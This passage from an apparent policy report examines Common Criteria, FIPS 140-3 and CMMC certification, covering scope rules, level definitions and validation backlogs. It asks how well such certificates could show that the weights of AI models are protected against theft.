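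Mutual recognition makes this harder to fix, because a government that accepts another country's certificates can't easily call them worthless. Anderson thought German evaluations were extremely demanding, while Spain and Hungary let laboratories be lenient with vendors. He also thought nobody inside the system could say so without causing a diplomatic incident. An evaluation in Germany might cost three times as much as one in Hungary.

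Anderson and his coauthors also knew of no laboratory that had ever lost its license. That could mean governments don't enforce their standards, or that few laboratories have done badly enough to lose one. Most of the evidence is individual cases and what insiders told the researchers. It would be more convincing to compare how often serious flaws turned up in products evaluated by different laboratories.

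A case involving British payment terminals shows what a laboratory may approve when no government checks its work. Banks advertised the terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated", and the relevant profile required that tampering with one should cost at least $25,000. Murdoch and colleagues showed that an attacker could capture card details and PINs from one model by cutting a small hole in the case and inserting a paperclip. The banks' trade association had used a licensed laboratory, kept its name secret and skipped the final step, government certification. The case is therefore weaker evidence against government oversight than it first appears, although GCHQ, the British agency responsible for the scheme, failed to protect the Common Criteria name when it didn't stop the banks from using it.

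### Taking the scope away from the vendor

In October 2008, NIAP was still accepting products for evaluation that either met a US government profile or aimed for EAL4 (NIAP, 2008). It then gradually abandoned EALs. Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* dates the change to October 2009, while Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing* gives 2013 as the year NIAP stopped accepting EAL-based evaluations. Both are vendors' accounts, and they may describe the start and end of the same transition.

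They also emphasize different reasons than the consultancies do. Forum Systems blames vendors who chose a narrow scope and then advertised a high level without mentioning the narrow scope. Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* describes an "arms race" between vendors for higher levels, which made evaluations slower and more expensive because laboratories had to review more documents.

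NIAP now requires exact conformance to an approved profile. The vendor must claim every mandatory requirement in the profile and any that apply because of the product's features, and can't add its own. If the profile for firewalls covers administrators' web pages, the vendor in the earlier example can no longer leave out its flawed page. Two firewalls that meet the same profile are also much easier to compare than two EAL4 firewalls whose vendors wrote their own lists.

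A vendor could still narrow the scope by choosing a profile that covered only part of its product. According to atsec's *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, NIAP addressed this in February 2025 by requiring the evaluation to include the product's core functionality, which it defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". If a product has wireless networking, for example, NIAP may ask why the vendor left out the requirements for wireless devices. The rule means a vendor can't easily advertise a feature to customers and then call it peripheral in the evaluation. Vendors have a strong reason to comply because, as the DoD Office of Inspector General notes, commercial IT products for US national security systems must meet NIAP's requirements.

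The international rules changed in a similar direction. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement originally accepted each other's certificates up to EAL4. The 2014 revision lowered the general limit to EAL2, optionally with flaw remediation. A certificate can still be recognized up to EAL4 if it follows a collaborative Protection Profile, which international groups of experts develop and several national schemes approve. A smart card that earns EAL5 in France without such a profile therefore counts only as EAL2 in the US.

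These reforms made certificates easier to compare, but a vendor with an unusual product may now have no suitable profile and so no way into the US scheme. Corsec's *Deconstructing Common Criteria* notes that an evaluation with a custom Security Target and an EAL is still possible elsewhere. Exact conformance also prevents a vendor from getting credit for protections beyond the profile.

The laboratory may also examine the product less deeply. NIAP's profiles typically require only AVA_VAN.1 vulnerability analysis, whereas EAL4 requires AVA_VAN.3, but the profiles also specify tests for each type of product. Corsec considers this approach different rather than less secure. That seems right for common mistakes the profile tests for, such as accepting an expired digital certificate, but less convincing for an unusual flaw that a skilled attacker might find by studying the design.

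NIAP has tried to make the search for known flaws more consistent. atsec's *Crucial Updates to Vulnerability Mitigation* describes a May 2025 policy that sets mandatory search terms for the laboratory and specifies which vulnerabilities keep a product off the approved list. These searches still won't find unpublished flaws, because they cover only public sources.

The quality of a shared profile also depends on who writes it. Anderson thought that vendors had captured the collaborative profiles outside Europe. His example was certified fax machines, which only have to behave as a fax machine normally would and don't have to encrypt faxes. He also accused smart card makers of using strict requirements to raise their competitors' costs, so industry influence can make a profile too demanding as well as too weak. Government authorship doesn't guarantee a demanding profile either, since the one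 that assumed friendly users for Windows 2000 came from the NSA.

### A scope statement for model weights

Suppose an AI developer wants a certificate at SL3 and is free to write its own scope. It might propose the following hypothetical statement:

> The certified system is the production cluster at the company's main data center, which stores and runs the company's current flagship model. The evaluation covers attempts by outsiders and ordinary employees to copy the model's weights over the network. It assumes that system administrators are trustworthy and that connected systems follow the company's security policy. The certificate applies to the configuration in use on March 1.

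This sounds reasonable, and an honest laboratory could confirm every claim in it. The table shows which copies of the developer's weights the certificate would not cover, or would cover only partly.

| Copy of the weights | Covered? | Part of the statement responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The flagship model on the production servers | Partly | Administrators are "trustworthy", so theft by one of them doesn't count |
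| Copies saved during training | No | Only the "production cluster" is inside the boundary |
| Copies that researchers use for experiments | No | Only the "production cluster" is inside the boundary |
| Backups at another site | No | Only the "main data center" is inside the boundary |
| Copies at a cloud provider or a customer's site | No | Only the "main data center" is inside the boundary |
| An unreleased successor | No | Only the "current flagship model" is inside the boundary |
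| Copies on servers added in April | No | The configuration is the one "in use on March 1" |

The successor could easily be the company's most valuable model. Copies in the training and research environments may also be easier to steal, because more people need to work with them directly. Even for the one copy that is partly covered, the developer has assumed that some of the insiders SL3 is supposed to stop can be trusted. A certificate with this scope could still be labeled "SL3".

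## What does a FIPS 140-3 level certify, and could model weights qualify?

A FIPS 140-3 level certifies how well a cryptographic module protects its keys and other secrets. Model weights couldn't earn a level because they are data that a module encrypts, and they have to leave the module before anyone can run the model. A developer can use certified modules to guard the keys to its weights. This protects stored copies well but gives little protection to copies that are running.

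### The module and its boundary

A cryptographic key is a short secret, often 256 bits long, that controls how data is encrypted and decrypted. A cryptographic module stores and uses keys. It can be a chip, a card inside a server, a locked box in a rack or a software library. The module's boundary is an explicit perimeter around all of its components. The application that calls the module to encrypt data is usually outside the boundary.

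The vendor draws the boundary, much as it does in a Common Criteria Security Target, but it has less freedom over what to claim. Every module faces the same eleven areas of requirements, which NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) takes from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:

- specification of the module
- interfaces
- roles, services and authentication
- software and firmware security
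- operational environment (the operating system and computer on which the module runs)
- physical security
- non-invasive security (resistance to attacks that don't touch the module, such as measuring its power consumption)
- management of keys and other sensitive parameters
- self-tests
- life-cycle assurance (how the vendor designs, tests and delivers the module)
- mitigation of other attacks

The testing rules turn each requirement into a statement that must be true of the module. For each statement, they list the evidence the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must carry out. An accredited laboratory does the testing, and the CMVP reviews its report before issuing a certificate. This process is closer to the specification-based approach the US now prefers under Common Criteria than to an EAL evaluation.

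FIPS 140 dates from 1994, and NIST has revised it twice. Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, could remain active only until September 21, 2026, according to NIST. The international standard is now in its third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), but the CMVP's guidance still refers to the 2012 edition.

### What each level adds

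The table combines a summary by atsec (2019) with explanations from a retired draft of the standard by NIST (2009).

| Level | Authentication of operators | Tamper evidence | Tamper response | Environmental attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None required | None, only production-grade components | None | None |
| 2 | By role or by identity | An opaque cover, with seals, coatings or locks that show or resist opening | None | None |
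| 3 | By individual identity | A strong enclosure or coating that also blocks probing | Erases unencrypted keys when someone opens a cover or door | Built-in protection or laboratory testing |
| 4 | By at least two factors, such as a password and a physical token | A complete protective envelope | Erases unencrypted keys when someone penetrates the envelope from any direction | Built-in protection, plus defenses against deliberately induced faults |

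With role-based authentication, a module only has to check that someone may act as an administrator. At Level 3 it must also identify the person, so a log can record who used a key.

Tamper evidence helps only if somebody inspects the device afterwards. A thief who breaks the seal on a Level 2 module may have the keys long before anyone notices. A Level 3 module destroys its unencrypted keys as the cover opens.

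In an environmental attack, an attacker pushes a module outside its normal temperature or voltage range to try to make it malfunction and reveal a secret. At Level 3, the vendor can either build in protection or have the laboratory test whether extreme conditions compromise the module. At Level 4, the vendor must build in protection. NIST is still filling in the rules, and its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists new guidance on environmental testing from November 20, 2026.

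Level 3 also tightens the rules for moving keys in and out by hand. Levels 1 and 2 allow people to enter a key unencrypted, but Levels 3 and 4 require them to encrypt it, use a protected channel or split it so that no single person knows all of it.

Higher levels mainly improve the protection around the key, not the encryption. ISO/IEC notes that the cryptographic techniques are identical at all four levels, so a file encrypted by a Level 4 module is no harder to decipher than the same file encrypted by a Level 1 module with the same algorithm and an equally random key. To a lesser extent, the levels also grade assurance, since Level 3 requires more detailed testing by the vendor and Level 4 requires more precise design documentation.

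A higher level is not always better, because NIST designed the levels for different surroundings, from guarded facilities to completely unprotected locations. A payment machine on a street corner may need Level 4 because anybody can carry it off and drill into it. In a data center, walls and guards can provide some of that physical protection.

NIST has not set test metrics for one of the eleven areas, security against non-invasive attacks. It described requirements against these attacks as the major change in FIPS 140-3, and atsec's summary shows mandatory testing for them at Levels 3 and 4. But as of May 2025, the area was "not applicable" by default and vendors had to put any such claims under "mitigation of other attacks", according to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025). A Level 3 certificate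 from that time is therefore not enough to show that a module resists attacks that measure its power use.

### How the area ratings become one level

The laboratory rates the module separately in each area, and the overall level is the lowest rating in any area that applies. For example, a device might reach Level 4 for physical security and Level 3 everywhere else, except that it authenticates operators only by role. Role-based authentication meets only Level 2, so the whole device is rated Level 2.

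This rule prevents a vendor from offsetting weak authentication with strong physical security, which is consistent with RAND's approach to its own levels. It also makes the overall level a coarse summary, because a module with a single Level 1 area gets the same rating as a module at Level 1 in every area.

NIST's *Certificate #4985* illustrates both the rule and its main exception. It covers the OpenSSL FIPS Provider, a software library that applications use for encryption. The library reached Level 3 for life-cycle assurance but is Level 1 overall. Physical security and non-invasive security are marked "N/A" and don't lower its overall level. sec-certs' *OpenSSL FIPS Provider* dates the certificate to March 11, 2025, and it is valid for five years.

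The physical exemption is sensible because software has no case to seal, but it means that the same level can involve very different protection. At Level 2, a hardware module must have tamper evidence, while a software module can have none. A buyer can tell the difference only by reading the list of exceptions under the level number. The 2009 draft limited software modules to Level 2 overall because Levels 3 and 4 were not available to them in every area, and atsec's summary of the final standard likewise lists no operating-system requirements above Level 2.

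### A Level 1 library and a Level 3 hardware module

A hardware security module is a dedicated device that stores keys and uses them on behalf of other computers. An application sends it data, and the device returns the result without having to reveal the key.

If a server uses a Level 1 library, its keys are in the server's ordinary memory, where an attacker with full control of the server can copy them. The attacker can then decrypt stolen files elsewhere for as long as the keys remain in use. If a Level 3 hardware module holds the keys and its owner has configured it never to export them, the attacker can use them only by sending requests to the module, and only while still in control of the server. That gives the owner a chance to notice the requests and block them without replacing the keys.

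The difference is even larger if someone steals the equipment. Opening the Level 3 module should erase its unencrypted keys, while the library relies entirely on the protections of the computer it runs on.

OpenSSL's certificate also carries the condition "No assurance of the minimum strength of generated SSPs (e.g., keys)". NIST's *Caveats* explains that the random input for these keys comes from outside the module and that the CMVP hasn't evaluated it. If that input were predictable, an attacker might guess the keys even though the library worked as tested.

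But an attacker with valid credentials can get either module to decrypt whatever those credentials allow. A higher level only makes the credentials harder to fake.

### What the certificate leaves out

NIST warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and makes the operator responsible for deciding whether the module's protection is enough. The laboratory doesn't examine the surrounding system, so security failures there wouldn't affect the module's certificate. For example, an application might encrypt customer records with a validated module and then write an unencrypted copy to a log file. An administrator with permission to decrypt everything might sell the data. An attacker who gets into one office laptop might be able to reach the server that holds the decrypted data.

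Even inside the boundary, the certificate covers one version in a tested environment, often with conditions. Many modules are validated only "when operated in approved mode", which means the owner can also run them in a way the certificate doesn't cover. Some hardware can run at more than one overall level depending on how the owner sets it up, so a device bought as Level 3 may not be running at Level 3.

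The standard also specifies little about how capable an attacker a module should stop. NIST gives hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples of attackers, and describes the main goal of a security system as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That goal is extremely demanding for the weights of an advanced AI model. FIPS 140-3 covers modules that protect sensitive but unclassified information, and none of its levels specifies an attacker's budget, staff or deadline, so there is no sound way to convert Level 3 or Level 4 into one of RAND's operational capacity classes.

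### Testing weights against the standard

ISO/IEC defines a key as a sequence of symbols that controls a cryptographic transformation. Weights control the output of a model, so they aren't keys. The standard also protects "critical security parameters", a wider category that includes passwords, but the category is limited to secrets whose exposure would compromise the module itself. Copying the weights doesn't compromise the module that encrypted them, so they count as ordinary data.

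The way developers use model weights is a bigger obstacle to certification than the absence of weights from the list of protected secrets. A hardware module can keep a key inside for years because the key is tiny and the module can perform every operation that requires it. A one-terabyte weight file is about 31 billion times as long as a 256-bit key, and using it means running the model on accelerators, the specialized chips that perform the calculations. A large model is spread over several accelerators, and a developer with many customers runs many copies, so usable weights can sit in the memory of thousands of chips at once. An ordinary hardware security module could decrypt the file, but it would then have to send the decrypted weights to all those chips.

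A developer could try drawing a much larger boundary that includes the accelerators. The definitions leave some room for this, because ISO/IEC allows an approved process to include non-cryptographic functions and gives a banking transaction as an example. A single sealed server that decrypts weights and runs the model internally might fit that description.

Level 3 becomes much less practical for a data center, because every cover and door would need tamper detection, and technicians would set it off whenever they opened a server to replace a failed part. The required response also might not protect the weights. It erases unencrypted keys, but weights aren't critical security parameters, so the module could meet the requirement while leaving them readable in memory.

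Software updates cause another problem. The certificate names the version that the laboratory tested, and any modification by the user voids the validation. Vendors can change their modules, but code changes generally have to go back through a laboratory and the CMVP, which takes time. AI developers constantly change the software that runs their models, to make it faster or support new features. If that software is inside the boundary, each change puts the certificate at risk. Leaving it outside lets the developer change it freely, but then the certificate doesn't cover the programs that handle the decrypted weights.

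If a cryptographic module loses its validation, the data it encrypts counts as unencrypted for a federal user, because the CMVP's manual treats unvalidated cryptography as no protection. A developer that repaired a flaw in its own copy of a validated library could therefore make its weights safer and still have them count as unencrypted.

Even if these obstacles were overcome, a certificate would not address the misuse of authorized access. Researchers load weights to run experiments, engineers move them between clusters, and automated services read them whenever a server starts. A thief who takes over one of their accounts doesn't need to break the encryption, because the module will decrypt the weights on request. Level 4's two-factor authentication would make it harder to impersonate an employee, but it wouldn't stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights.

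RAND's more recent list of controls, in *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, gives a rough idea of how much of the problem is cryptographic. It recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, with hardware-based encryption for stored copies. The longer version of the list has 19 controls for the weights of deployed models. Five involve encryption, and a sixth uses hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. The other 13 are mostly measures such as restricting access, dividing up networks, posting guards and patching software. A certificate for cryptographic modules would not cover most of the 19 controls, though the count doesn't show how much each one matters.

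### What validated modules can cover

Much of this criticism applies to treating a module certificate as a certificate for the weights, not to using the modules. Encryption reduces the problem of guarding terabytes of data to guarding a short key, as long as nobody is using the data.

That is valuable for copies that aren't in use. If a developer encrypts its backups and keeps the keys in a hardware module, someone who steals the backup disks gets nothing usable. The developer can also retire an old copy by destroying its key, even if it can't find every disk that holds the copy. Validated encryption would therefore be a fairly cheap way to cover the off-site backups that the hypothetical SL3 scope statement left out.

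Validated modules can also encrypt the links between data centers, so that a spy who taps a cable can't read the weights. And they can provide the cryptography for attestation, in which a machine proves to an outsider what it is and which software it is running. The machine produces a record that can include hashes of its software, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the code. ISO/IEC's 2025 edition defines attestation and refers to standards for it in a new annex. The 2012 edition, which the CMVP still uses, has no such annex, so a current FIPS certificate may cover the algorithm that signs the record without establishing that the record is accurate.

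The remaining gap is when the model is running. RAND's encryption controls mention the storage, transit and generation of weights, but none mentions weights in an accelerator's memory while the model serves customers.

### How much confidential computing helps

Confidential computing addresses that gap. A processor sets aside an isolated environment that neither the server's administrators nor its other software, including the operating system, can read. Before the weights arrive, the environment sends an attestation record to a key server, which releases the decryption key only if the record matches a list of approved software. The environment then decrypts the weights internally, and anyone outside it sees encrypted data or nothing.

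RAND's 2024 report included confidential computing among its priority recommendations for AI developers. The technology was then well established on general-purpose processors but new on accelerators, where Nvidia had introduced it with the H100. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, extended the protection to the links between accelerators, which matters because large models don't fit on one chip. In January 2026, Nvidia announced a version for its Rubin generation that covers a whole rack of processors and accelerators.

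For a model that serves customers, this can keep the weights out of reach of the cloud provider's staff, most of the developer's own administrators and a large amount of complicated software. Without it, anyone who administers the servers or breaks into the operating system may be able to read the weights. The developer must still trust the code inside the environment, the people who approve that code, and the chip's hardware and firmware.

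Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can add one that copies out the weights, and the attestation will correctly report that approved software is running. A developer can require several people to agree to each change, but that protection comes from staff procedures rather than the chip. An honest mistake in approved code could also leak the weights.

Physical attacks are another limit. In 2025, academic researchers attached inexpensive equipment to server memory and extracted secrets from isolated environments on widely used processors, including the keys that sign attestation records. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one and receive the weights. Processor makers generally don't promise to stop attackers who have this kind of physical access. That exclusion may be acceptable if the threat is a remote criminal group, but an SL4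 or SL5 attacker could bribe a technician or intercept a server on its way to the data center.

Model weights are harder to protect in research than in production. A production system can run the same approved program for days, while researchers constantly write new code and often need to examine the weights directly. An environment that lets them run any code offers little protection against them, but requiring approval for every experiment slows research. Confidential computing is therefore likely to cover a developer's production servers long before its training and research systems, which hold the most valuable unreleased models.

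FIPS validation could cover part of such a system. The CMVP has rules for validating a cryptographic subsystem within a larger chip, so an accelerator's encryption engine could in principle receive its own certificate. But the certificate would cover only that engine, and the weights would leave it decrypted and enter the rest of the accelerator.

### One developer, one Level 3 module

A hypothetical developer encrypts each weight file with a separate data key, then encrypts all the data keys with a master key that never leaves a Level 3 hardware module. When a production server starts, it logs in to the module and sends an encrypted data key. The module decrypts the key and returns it over a protected connection. The server then uses the key to decrypt the weights and loads them into its accelerators.

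This is a good design, and the developer can truthfully tell customers that a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 module protects the keys to its weights. The table shows what the module's certificate covers, assuming the developer has configured the module according to its instructions.

| Part of the system | Certified at Level 3? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The master key inside the module | Yes | Protecting it is the module's purpose |
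| The module's encryption and its login checks | Yes | Both are inside the boundary |
| A data key after the server receives it | No | It has left the boundary |
| The server's encryption software | No | It needs its own certificate, probably at Level 1 |
| Encrypted weight files and backups | No, but they benefit | They are useless without a data key, if the server's software encrypted them properly |
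| Decrypted weights in the accelerators | No | They are outside the boundary |
| The choice of which people and services may log in | No | The module enforces the developer's choices without judging them |
| The network between the servers and the internet | No | It is outside the boundary |
| Unencrypted copies that researchers made earlier | No | The module has no connection to them |

Suppose an attacker steals the login credentials of the service that starts production servers and uses them to request a data key. The module authenticates the attacker as the service, decrypts the data key correctly and records the request. The attacker can then decrypt a weight file and send it out over the network in small pieces, even though every certified part has worked as certified.

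Adding confidential computing would make this theft harder, because the attacker would need both stolen credentials and a machine that could show it was running approved software. The attacker could still look for a flaw in that software, corrupt someone who approves it or find one of the researchers' old copies. The module's Level 3 certificate doesn't cover any of these three routes, although SL3 is meant to cover them all.

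## What happens while a cryptographic module waits for validation?

While a module waits, its vendor can't sell it as validated, and buyers who need a validated module have to keep using an older one. In 2024, the government's part of the process took about two years. By November 2026, most modules waited no more than about a month for review to start, but testing and review together could still take a year and a half or more.

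### From algorithm test to certificate

Validation starts with the module's encryption algorithms. A companion program checks each algorithm's output against known answers, according to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The vendor also hires an accredited laboratory to test the whole module and has to correct any problems the laboratory finds.

Laboratory testing can take longer than the government's review. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) lists 210 modules under test on March 8, 2026. One of them, an encrypted storage device from Apricorn, had been listed since November 2024. Apricorn (2026) announced the device's Level 3 validation on September 10, so it spent at least 16 months at the laboratory and at most about six months with the CMVP.

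After testing, the laboratory sends its report to the CMVP and pays a fee before a reviewer starts work. The reviewer sends comments and the laboratory answers them until the reviewer has no more objections. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* (2025), the CMVP puts a module on hold if the laboratory doesn't reply within 90 days, and normally drops it after 180 days. It may also drop a module that hasn't finished within two years of entering review. If a module passes, its certificate normally lasts five years.

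The table shows how long an Amazon security component and an Intel networking module spent at each stage before reaching the final paperwork in mid-2026. The figures come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for each module.

| Stage | Amazon | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 329 days | 250 days |
| Review | 25 days | 50 days |
| Comments and replies | 23 days | 41 days |
| Total | 377 days | 341 days |

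Both modules joined the queue in 2025, and the first stage has since become much shorter. On November 26, 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* included 181 modules, 173 of them named. Only 13 of the named modules were waiting for a review to start, and nine of those had waited about a month or less. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025, and the list doesn't include the reasons.

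Most of the other modules were under review (69) or in the comment stage, where 51 were waiting for a laboratory to respond and 20 for the CMVP. Adding government reviewers would therefore not remove all of the remaining delay. The later stages still take months. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) gives May 19 as the submission date for a SafeLogic module, which was still in the comment stage six months later.

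### Why the queue grew

The move to FIPS 140-3 worsened an existing backlog. In September 2020, days before laboratories could start submitting modules under the new standard, NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page already reported a "significant backlog". For the next year, the program accepted new modules under both FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3.

The first FIPS 140-3 certificates, for four Apple modules, came more than two years after testing began, according to atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022). Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* counted only 19 completed modules by about May 2024. By then, the government's part of the process took 728 days under FIPS 140-3, up from 647 the previous October. Under the old standard, it took about 400 days.

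The program was also short of staff. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimated that it had about 15 people. The program had 236 modules in process in September 2025 and issued a total of seven validations in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years.

### How NIST shortened the wait

In February 2024, NIST announced interim validation for modules that laboratories had submitted before 2024. The CMVP relied more on the laboratory's report and less on its own checks, and the certificate lasted two years instead of five. Vendors could still choose to wait for a full review, according to a copy of NIST's notice in *FIPS 140 validation* from HCAI, a California health agency. Interim validation closed in December 2024.

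atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* describes interim certificates as having "reduced assurance" because of the less rigorous review. The levels stayed the same, so an interim Level 3 certificate rests on weaker evidence than an ordinary one. Lawlor thought the change hadn't shortened waits much.

NIST also planned to complete 24 reviews a month from January 2025. Certificate numbers suggest that it fell well short of that rate at first and later exceeded it. If the numbers have no gaps, the CMVP issued about 13 certificates a month between March 11, 2025 (#4985) and January 6, 2026 (#5116), about 37 a month from then until June 1 (#5294), and about 53 a month from then until November 13 (#5582). The first three dates come from sec-certs, with the second and third in its *Rocky Linux 9 OpenSSL FIPS Provider* and *Oracle Linux 9 OpenSSL FIPS Provider*, and the last comes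 from atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*.

These rates overstate the number of full reviews. Oracle's June 2026 certificate, for example, expires in August 2029, probably because it inherited the end date of an earlier one. The increase is still large, and a likely cause is the shorter, more focused review that the CMVP introduced in late 2025 for some modules, such as Level 1 software. Lawlor reported a target of no queue by mid-2026. By November NIST had nearly cleared the queue of modules waiting to enter review, although the total in process had fallen only from 236 to 181.

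Fees help pay for the reviews and discourage careless submissions. NIST charges laboratories extra when a report takes too much of its reviewers' time, and it can give them penalty points for errors. A laboratory that collects 12 points in two years faces a recommendation to suspend its accreditation. Fees can also cause delays. During the US government shutdown in October 2025, reviewers kept working, but the staff who processed payments did not.

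Automation has probably contributed less so far. Laboratories now submit some information in a structured form that software can check, as atsec's *First SP800-140Br1 compliant FIPS 140-3 certificates* explains. NIST wants software to review much more of the test evidence, but its practical guide was still a draft open for comment until June 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *NIST Modernizes Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

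### The end of FIPS 140-2

*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list on September 21, 2026, as planned.

Existing customers could keep running the modules. But Allison notes in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that under NIST's definition of "historical," agencies "should not include" such modules in new purchases. A vendor whose replacement was still in the queue could therefore lose new federal sales even though nobody had found a flaw in its old module.

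Vendors waiting for validation often tell buyers that their module is on the in-process list, according to SecurityBrief US. The listing is some evidence of progress, since a laboratory has finished its tests, but NIST warns that it doesn't guarantee validation.

### Fixing a flaw can cost the certificate

When a vendor repairs a flaw, the certificate still covers only the old version. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated August 2026) recommends installing the repair quickly and then seeking an expedited validation, but leaves the decision to each organization. The decision is difficult for federal agencies because NIST also treats unvalidated cryptography as no protection at all.

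OpenSSL, a widely used library, has disclosed 57 vulnerabilities since it released version 3.1.2 of its cryptographic module, according to its *CVEs and the FIPS provider*. Six were inside a module's boundary, and one of those affected only a later version. Customers could therefore fix most of the 57 without changing the validated module.

One of the other five flaws could reveal information about a secret key through the time the module takes to create a certain kind of digital signature. OpenSSL repaired it in version 3.1.8, but the certificate still named 3.1.2. A federal buyer had two main options:

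- **Keep 3.1.2.** The buyer has a valid certificate and a known flaw. OpenSSL's advice is to avoid creating these signatures where an attacker could be running software in the same data center, which is hard for a customer of a shared cloud service to rule out.
- **Install 3.1.8.** The buyer no longer has the flaw but has no certificate for the module that protects its data.

The first option makes sense if the buyer never uses these signatures. The second is probably safer for a buyer who depends on them in a shared data center, even though it looks worse in an audit.

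OpenSSL (2025) announced in October 2025 that it had submitted version 3.5.4 of its module for validation. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that the resulting certificate covers version 3.5.9 and came in November 2026, about 19 months after the first 3.5 release. Version 3.5.9 fixes two module flaws that remained in 3.5.4, so a certificate for 3.5.4 would have been out of date when issued.

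Many buyers then have to wait for a manufacturer to release a new version of its product with the validated module. As Hurst explains, the manufacturer may build OpenSSL directly into the product, so updating the copy on the customer's server does not update the one in the product.

NIST's manual offers faster routes for smaller changes:

| Change to the module | What the laboratory and CMVP require | Result |
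|---|---|---|
| No effect on its security requirements | Tests of whatever the change affects | Same certificate and end date |
| Repair of a published vulnerability | Tests of the affected requirements and a short set of standard tests | Same certificate and end date, but usually without the flawed version |
| Changes to less than 30 percent of its security features | A full set of standard tests, compliance with the latest guidance and a place in the main queue | New certificate |
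| Larger changes | Complete testing as a new module and a place in the main queue | New certificate |

The vulnerability route doesn't require the vendor to meet guidance published since the original submission. But the laboratory must confirm that the vendor changed nothing unrelated to the flaw, so a vendor that normally combines repairs with new features has to prepare a separate release. Once the CMVP approves the repair, it usually removes the flawed version from the certificate. Customers who kept the old version because it was validated are then using an unvalidated module until they update.

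### What similar delays would mean for AI models

The table shows how many newer models a developer would have released by the time a model's security certificate arrived, if a regulator certified each AI model separately and the developer applied on the day it released the model. The three delays are roughly the time the SafeLogic module had already waited by November 2026, the time the Amazon module took, and the time Corsec reported for May 2024. None includes laboratory testing.

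| Time to certify | New model every 6 weeks | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 months | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 24 months | 17 | 8 | 4 |

In every case, the certificate would arrive after the developer had released a replacement. It would still have some value, because old weights can be worth stealing. But the newest model would always be uncertified unless the developer delayed its release. Software vendors already face a milder version of this problem. The first version of the Go programming language's cryptographic module entered review in December 2025. By February 2026, a later version had passed algorithm testing, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026).

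A certificate for the hosting environment could avoid most of this. It would cover the servers, key storage, access rules and software that protect whichever model the developer installs. For a new model in the same environment, the developer would only need to show that it had installed the weights correctly. It would then have to wait for a 12-month assessment before the first certificate, but not for every release.

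This only works if the environment is fairly stable. Suppose the developer changes its hosting software once a week and one change in ten affects the certified part, which is close to the share of OpenSSL's vulnerabilities that were inside a module. The developer would need about five reassessments a year, or one every ten weeks. If each CMVP-style review took three months, the next change would arrive before the last review had finished, and the software in use would almost never match the certificate. If each took two weeks, the environment would be out of its certified state for about ten weeks a year.

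## What does a CMMC level require, and why did five levels become three?

A CMMC level sets a fixed list of security requirements that a defense contractor must meet on the systems that handle certain government information. The level also determines who checks whether the contractor meets them. The Department of Defense published five levels in 2020 and cut them to three in 2021, after companies objected to the cost and complexity and before any contract had required a level.

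### When contractors vouched for themselves

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that is sensitive but not classified, such as some technical details of weapons. Since the end of 2017, defense contracts have generally required companies that hold CUI on their own systems to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. Companies mostly judged their own compliance.

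The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found deficiencies at all nine contractors assessed, in basics such as strong passwords, multifactor authentication and fixing known vulnerabilities. Auditors had picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more, but dropped 17, mostly because they had no controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own networks or their contracts had expired. Contracting offices had no process for verifying security before awarding a contract, and they didn't always know which contractors held CUI. Inside Defense reports similar findings from an Inspector General's audit of contractors that do military research.

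Nine companies from a nonrandom sample can't show how common the problem was, but GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2021) has better evidence. The department's assessment center, DIBCAC, assessed 110 companies in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and only about 16 percent could show that they met every requirement. With later assessments included, the share had risen to about 22 percent by October 2021. These figures show that a contractor's promise to meet the full list was usually untrue, but they don't show how weak the typical contractor was, because a company that missed one requirement counts the same as one that missed fifty.

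Congress ordered the department to create a framework for contractor cybersecurity by February 1, 2020. The department published CMMC two days early.

### The five levels of 2020

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* (2020) required both practices and processes. Practices are things a company does, such as limiting who can log in. Processes show how firmly those practices are part of the company's routine. If a company backs up its files only because one employee remembers to do it, it has the practice but not the process.

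| 2020 level | Practices, including lower levels | Process requirement added | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | None | Protect federal contract information |
| 2 | 72 | Written policies and documented practices | Serve as a step toward Level 3 |
| 3 | 130 | A plan with the resources to carry it out | Protect CUI |
| 4 | 156 | Reviews of whether the practices work | Protect CUI from advanced persistent threats |
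| 5 | 171 | A standard approach across the organization | Protect CUI from advanced persistent threats |

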